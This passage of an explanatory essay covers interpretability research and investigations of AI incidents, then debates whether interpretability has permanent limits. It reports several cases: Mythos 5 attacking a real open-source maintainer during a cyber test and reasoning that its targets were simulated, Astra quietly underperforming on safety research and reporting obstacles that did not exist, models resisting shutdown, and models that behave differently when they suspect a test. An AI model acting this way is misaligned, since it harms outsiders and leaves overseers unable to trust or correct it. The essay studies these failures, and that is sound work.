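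Even then, the researchers would not know why the direction mattered. The two prompts differ in more than whether there is a test. For instance, one mentions a user, so subtracting *v* also pushes the model towards whatever it associates with users. A random direction is a lenient comparison because it probably doesn't represent anything the model uses. Directions taken from other meaningful contrasts, such as formal and chatty prompts, would be a stricter one. Repeating the experiment with several pairs of prompts would also help, since Noël found that rewording the ordinary prompts could reverse the trend in a similar measure.

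A low figure would also be ambiguous, because a model that still never misbehaved after the edit might be well behaved or might still partly recognize the test. The experiment most clearly shows that researchers could not take the original 0% at face value once they had reason to think the model knew about the test. Working on the activations helped here in a way that rewriting the prompt could not easily have done.

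### Did Mythos 5 think its target was real?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

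During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have made an honest mistake, known they were real and carried on anyway, or persuaded itself of a conclusion that allowed it to finish the task. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers were still unsure in August how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

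Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used replays to try to distinguish between these explanations. On a long task, the system regularly condenses the history into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before a key step in the attack and replaced words such as "persona" that misdescribed real people. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. From each version, they either let the model continue, with a simulator generating the outside world's responses, or asked it questions about the situation.

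After about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still went on with the attack in every one of 25 runs. Anthropic ran replays of its own, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives some of the results:

| Replays by | Change to the model's notes | Result |
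|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reported by Infobae | none, before the attack | started the attack in 83% |
| | warning about harm to real people, before the attack | started it in 13% |
| | none, attack under way | stopped of its own accord in 2% |
| | evidence that the people were real, attack under way | stopped in 5% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 16 corrections, just before a key step | continued in 25 of 25 |
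| | the same, plus a section saying not to attack | continued in 3 of 25 |

Correcting the facts about the target did not stop the attack, at least once the model had committed to the plan, whereas an explicit order usually did. This suggests that a false belief about the target was not the whole cause. Anthropic attributes the difference between early and late warnings to "momentum", meaning that after several steps the model took its own progress notes as evidence that its approach had already been approved. This explanation also fits the institute's results, because its replays began late in the preparations.

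The replays are strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but they don't show that Mythos 5 knew what it was doing. A model may treat a person as simulated while it works and as real when somebody asks. In some runs, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was simulated, even though its summary said otherwise. The results also depend on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behavior in just three of the seven.

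### Reasons that all pointed the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have such files. A rarer one was that the clocks showed the year 2026, even though Mythos 5 came out in June of that year.

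Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model the researchers tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The clearly invalid arguments also all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. As Mythos 5 got further into the task, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence for this had not become stronger. The researchers conclude that it probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", most likely to complete the task. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they call their evidence for that indirect because they lacked information about the training.

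These findings are based on the model's behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, not on readings of its activations. Järviniemi and colleagues list this as a limitation because the reasoning and answers both come from the model being investigated, and it is unclear how anyone could verify them. They add that they could not have understood the incident without the written reasoning. However, it is hard to interpret what that reasoning leaves out. Among runs in which a model attacked, the share in which it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. In the rest, the model may never have considered the possibility, or may have considered it without writing it down.

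Researchers could search Mythos 5's activations for a signal that distinguishes real people from simulated ones, then compare its strength when the model is attacking and when it is answering questions. A difference would suggest that the model treats the maintainer differently in the two situations. The researchers would then have to strengthen the "real person" signal during the attack and see whether the model stops. Even a successful experiment would not explain why training had produced the habit.

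Bad reasoning can mislead the people and programs that watch a model. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, in a similar incident Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

### Better models or more suspicious ones?

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs, respectively.

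Anthropic appeared to have largely fixed the problem, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. As with Sonnet 4.5, the difficulty is that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. A natural next step would be an edit like the one Anthropic used on Sonnet, with suitable controls.

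In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were made up. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

### Poor work with no stated reason

OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, added unnecessary steps, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, discusses this puzzle at length.

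By changing the prompt, OpenAI confirmed that Astra did worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on matched tasks described as research into making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

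The description of the task made a difference, but this experiment doesn't show the motive. Astra might be undermining safety research on purpose. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, thinks it more likely that Astra finds the tasks dubious and doesn't want to refuse them openly, and he says there is no evidence of a strategy. The effect of telling Astra to be careful fits his explanation quite well, though a model with something to hide might also respond to that instruction. In the shutdown case, the researchers had a sentence for which the two explanations predicted different responses. Nobody seems to have found one for Astra yet.

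### The search box that wasn't there

In the cases so far, investigators had relatively little evidence from inside the model. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gathered a great deal of it about a much more ordinary fault in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of possible actions. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a used car, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

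The model might have garbled an item while copying it from the list, or it might have settled on a plan, such as searching, and invented an action to carry it out. The invented actions favour the second explanation, since they were often well formed and had sensible names like "Search" or "Explore". A probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, gave some further support. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning that it ranked a step that would lead to an invented action as riskier than one that would lead to a valid action 80% of the time. The problem therefore tends to be present before the model starts to write.

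Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 326 would normally be invented. The edit would fix about 277 of those and break about 47 valid ones, reducing bad actions from about 33% to about 10%. This is impressive as a repair but much weaker as an explanation, because a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. The direction must be partly tied to the prompt's layout, so it can't simply represent an intention to invent something.

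Attempts to find the responsible components were less successful. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened some attention heads and weakened some MLPs in many combinations, but the best combination fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying a single MLP tenfold did make the model invent actions, but these were often strings of nonsense, unlike its natural mistakes. An experimenter who only counted invalid actions would have wrongly concluded that this MLP caused the natural mistakes.

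Patching showed that the list of actions influences the model's choice, but not which property of the list causes the model's errors. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its own history when the researchers scrambled the list. When they deleted the valid action the model had chosen from the prompt, the model invented an action in only 38% of cases, so the lack of a suitable option is at most part of the cause. After that step, the original and edited runs had different histories, so the researchers could no longer compare them directly.

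Operators have a simpler remedy for this fault. An invented action is by definition not on the list, so a few lines of ordinary code can catch every one before the agent carries it out. No such check existed for the attack on the open-source project, because nobody could list in advance which people on the internet were part of the exercise.

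## Are the limits practical or unavoidable?

Some obstacles to inspecting a network have already shrunk. When Cammarata retrained an image model with newer engineering, he could interpret nearly every neuron in a layer that had been unreadable before. But several researchers argue that other limits will remain however good the tools become. They base this on the mathematics of searching, the amount of detail in the world, and the nature of evidence.

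### The search for a small circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how much computation it takes to find circuits in networks made of MLP layers. One problem they studied is deciding whether a network contains a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input.

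Checking every possible set of neurons quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. A network with 100 neurons has about 17 trillion different sets of ten. With 200 neurons and sets of 20, there are about 10<sup>27</sup>. A better method might avoid checking most of these, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, in this case by running the circuit once, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every large case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, including many scheduling and routing problems that people have worked on for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

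If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a proposed answer can be hard, because 100 on-or-off inputs have about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. This version of the problem belongs to a class called Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, which probably contains harder problems than NP does. For many such problems, even an approximate answer is hard to find.

Complete access to a network does not remove the difficulty, because the problem already includes all the weights. But concluding that nobody can explain trained networks requires three more assumptions: that these networks are as hard to explain as the worst cases, that an explanation has to be the smallest circuit, and that researchers need a method guaranteed to work every time.

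All three are doubtful. The proofs show that some networks are hard to search, but they don't show that training produces such networks. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems, even though scheduling is intractable in the worst case, because the problems they encounter have structure that makes them easier. Trained networks may have such structure too, though nobody has proved that they do. Worst-case hardness also doesn't rule out guarantees about a particular network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with such guarantees.

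Researchers can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues proved that researchers can easily find one that gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, and its output changes if all of them are off. If a researcher switches them off one by one, the output must change at some point. The circuit just before that point still gives the right output, and the neuron she switches off next is one it can't do without, though the circuit may also include hundreds of superfluous neurons. She can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range in which the change must lie.

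Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to find circuits. But the results do mean that a researcher who claims a circuit is the smallest possible needs separate evidence. The "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 shows why, since Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of its connections with little effect.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

Perhaps the trouble is less in finding an explanation than in the explanation's length. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue roughly as follows (Kording also worked on the microprocessor study):

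1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it that works.
2. Much of the world has no compact description.
3. A network that performs well in that world has to store its details in the weights.
4. So a trained network probably has no compact description that works as well as the network does.

They illustrate this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short strategy for Go. Even by a modest estimate, with 100 options at each of 800 moves, Go has 10<sup>1600</sup> possible games. A discovery that ruled out half of them would leave 5 × 10<sup>1599</sup>. Some rules of good play matter more than others, but any small set of them leaves out a lot of useful information.

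The everyday world is a harder case because people know many facts about it that no principle would let them work out. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. They know similar things about thousands of other kinds of object.

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying what can be described in a few pages: the network's architecture, the objective that training rewards, and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. Someone who knows these can build a variant for a new task, whereas the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the original task. They don't claim to have proved that trained networks are incomprehensible. They allow that someone may find a language for describing such networks compactly, and suggest that others look for a proof that it can't be done.

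The claim about balloons seems right, but the claim about understanding is too strict. An explanation of how a model finds a fact doesn't have to contain every fact the model knows. In the account of GPT-2 small, two heads fetch a country and a later MLP turns it into a capital. That account is short, although the list of capitals can't be shortened. Olah (2023) similarly argues in *Interpretability Dreams* that a database with a huge number of entries can still be understandable because the entries are organised. He found signs of similar organisation in networks, including families of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. In language models, some neurons seemed to respond to a particular word in a particular language, which suggests a family that varies by both word and language.

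Networks also sometimes replace details with a rule. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples for a long time and then quite suddenly starts to handle new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), measures of its internal complexity usually fall at the same time. This is encouraging for subjects like arithmetic, where there is a rule to find, but much less so for subjects without one.

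The proposed alternative also has a serious gap. The AuditBench models all started from the same Llama model, and many went through the same kind of training, but they ended up with different hidden behaviours because their training data differed. No one could have worked out which model favoured Russia from the architecture, objective and learning rule alone. Adding the data would fill the gap, but the description would no longer be compact.

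### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, use the argument about length to criticize the whole field. A leading model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph that explained the model would be over a billion times smaller. If such an explanation were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A shorter explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

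Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field's record supports this, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". They cite saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In that study, researchers took months to find the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without following each molecule.

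The comparison of sizes is a good argument against a paragraph that claims to explain everything a model does, but not against one that explains a single incident. For example, the model that disabled its own shutdown had conflicting instructions, and this explanation led to a correct prediction about what would stop the behavior. The argument about rare cases is stronger, because a summary that omits them can't support a promise that a model is safe. But it applies equally to summaries based on patterns across many neurons.

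Lillicrap and Kording also give a reason to doubt the comparison with the weather. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. But nerve cells differ from one another, and experience can have lifelong effects on them. The neurons of a trained network differ too, so averaging over them may discard important information.

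Christopher Potts thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, but he defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a fair answer to defeatism, though it doesn't show that a useful explanation can be short. Potts also gives specific examples of what the field has achieved. The discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for an alternative to the transformer. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find an image classifier that was among the best at the time.

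Potts concedes that he had no comparable success in safety to cite. When GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem.

### Could all the evidence still leave a choice?

A philosophical argument for permanent limits is much older than neural networks. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. If a researcher swaps an internal value and the model's answer doesn't change as predicted, she may be wrong about which algorithm the model uses. But she also assumed that the value lies along a straight direction and that the swap left the network in a normal state, and either assumption could be false instead. The philosopher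 W. V. O. Quine went further and argued that rival theories could fit all possible observations. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence.

Multiple realisability is the related idea that the same process can occur in different physical systems. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that creatures with very different nervous systems could all feel pain, so pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state. Two calculators with different wiring can both multiply by repeated addition, so knowing the algorithm doesn't reveal the parts. Knowing the parts doesn't always identify the algorithm either, as with the XOR network, which had 45,702 perfect explanations.

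The pessimistic conclusion assumes that some incompatible explanations would still fit the evidence, however much we gathered. This is less plausible for a network than for the universe, because a researcher can set any activation to any value and see what follows, while an astronomer can't rearrange the stars. In a small network, the researcher could map the results in as much detail as she likes. Two explanations that still predicted all the same results would differ only in how they group and label the parts. In a language model, the limit is practical. Nobody can run more than a tiny fraction of the possible interventions, so real disagreements may last for a very long time.

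Researchers still have to choose how to group the parts, but pluralists don't see this as a failure. They hold that different questions need different explanations. Why a model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome", for example, is a different question from why it answers "Paris" rather than "Lyon". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it and why. Someone who wants to steer a model needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

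Explanations also depend on theory, even when a computer seems to find them by itself. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder assumes that features lie along directions in activation space and that few are active at once. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers should work continuously with the field to examine such assumptions. Pluralism has limits, however, because two explanations that predict different results from the same swap cannot both be right, whatever questions they were meant to answer.

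### Explanations waiting inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this much pluralism, but believe there is something definite to discover. A network that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities in its training data. In their view, the steps by which it uses these regularities are an explanation that the network already contains, and the researcher's job is to extract it.

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demanding standard, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer and its output matches the network's output. If the pocket calculator works out 6 × 7 by adding 7 six times, an account based on doubling isn't faithful, because it reaches 42 without a running total of 21. The standard is harder to apply to a language model because somebody has to decide which activations count as "21", and that decision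 raises the ambiguities that came up with causal abstraction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what a correct explanation would be like, but they don't show that anyone can find one.

People might be unable to understand even a correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call ideas that matter to a model's computation but that no human could grasp "alien concepts". They propose a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people could understand everything important in the behaviour of such a system, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. A weaker version covers only most of the important behaviour. They present both versions as conjectures, without argument, and say that the field can't succeed unless at least the weaker one is true.

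### The ambitious programme

Olah argues for starting with the smallest parts because people easily fool themselves when they start with a theory. Image models often have a neuron that detects dogs' heads. In the layers just before it, other neurons detect snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can combine these to recognise a dog's head quite accurately. A researcher looking for a dog-head detector would therefore "find" one in a layer where the model has not yet built it. If the circuit were small enough, she could settle whether the model had built the detector there almost as if she were checking mathematics.

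Olah wants researchers to be able to inspect individual neurons when they need to check something, but he doesn't propose describing a whole model that way. Programmers likewise rarely think about individual machine instructions but can examine them when necessary. If different models learn many of the same features, work on one will make the next easier to study. AI could do much of the work, though Olah worries about relying on one AI to audit another.

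A complete list of a model's features would be very valuable. Ordinary tests measure a model's average behavior over a sample of inputs, but Olah would like to support claims such as "this model will never lie", which cover inputs nobody has tried. He suggests, very tentatively, that researchers could use a complete list of features to go through everything the model could do, though he wrote that this has "a significant chance of not working". Autoencoders have rebuilt artificial activations fairly well while missing most of their features, so a list can seem complete when it is far from it.

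Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, sees progress since then. The "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this in new models trained to have few connections, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Random neurons from those models were also much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits. Gao adds that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, which he takes as a reason to keep improving.

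A commenter on Gao's essay raised a difficulty that better circuits may not remove: models absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Gao might require only that a person could answer any single question about a model, given enough time. But to be certain of even one answer, that person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it, which again requires accounting for the whole model. If Gao instead accepts answers that are well supported but not certain, the commenter doubts that his programme would still differ from less ambitious ones.

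### Judging a method by its results

Neel Nanda once shared the ambitious hopes for interpretability, but by 2025 he thought the most ambitious version was "probably dead", as Rob Wiblin put it when introducing an interview with him. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had changed course. Feature dictionaries still left out a good deal, self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret, and models had begun to work over many steps with outside tools. Nanda and colleagues think networks have some readable structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which nobody has made much progress. Lillicrap and Kording hold a similar view about Go.

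The team now start with a task that has a measurable result and stands in for a goal they can't yet study directly, such as detecting deception in future models. They try the simplest methods first, including rewriting the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. They adopted this approach partly because of their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They spent months trying to rebuild activations more accurately, but couldn't say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from practical tests, such as one in which autoencoder features did worse than a simple probe.

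Nanda and colleagues' favourite example is an edit Anthropic's researchers used to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. The edit raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, and edits using autoencoder features did no better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction used for the edit might have contained something related to bad behaviour, though they doubt it. They also report that several other directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. These results make it hard to treat 8% as the true rate.

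Such work can still aim at understanding, as long as it leads to a prediction that could fail. Nanda and colleagues also warn against relying too much on the task chosen to test it. A lie detector that only recognises a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every model that lies without writing down its intention. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected uses. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do.

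Gao objects that a remedy nobody understands may stop working without warning. He compares using one to fixing a program by changing settings that sound relevant until the fault goes away. Future models may differ greatly from present ones, and someone who knows why a remedy works is more likely to foresee when it will fail.

The shutdown case gives his worry some support. Some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown after the research group Palisade gave them the clarification that had worked on Google DeepMind's model. Nanda and colleagues guess that such models tend to engage with anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including a script that would switch them off. They couldn't check this because they had no access to the models' internals.
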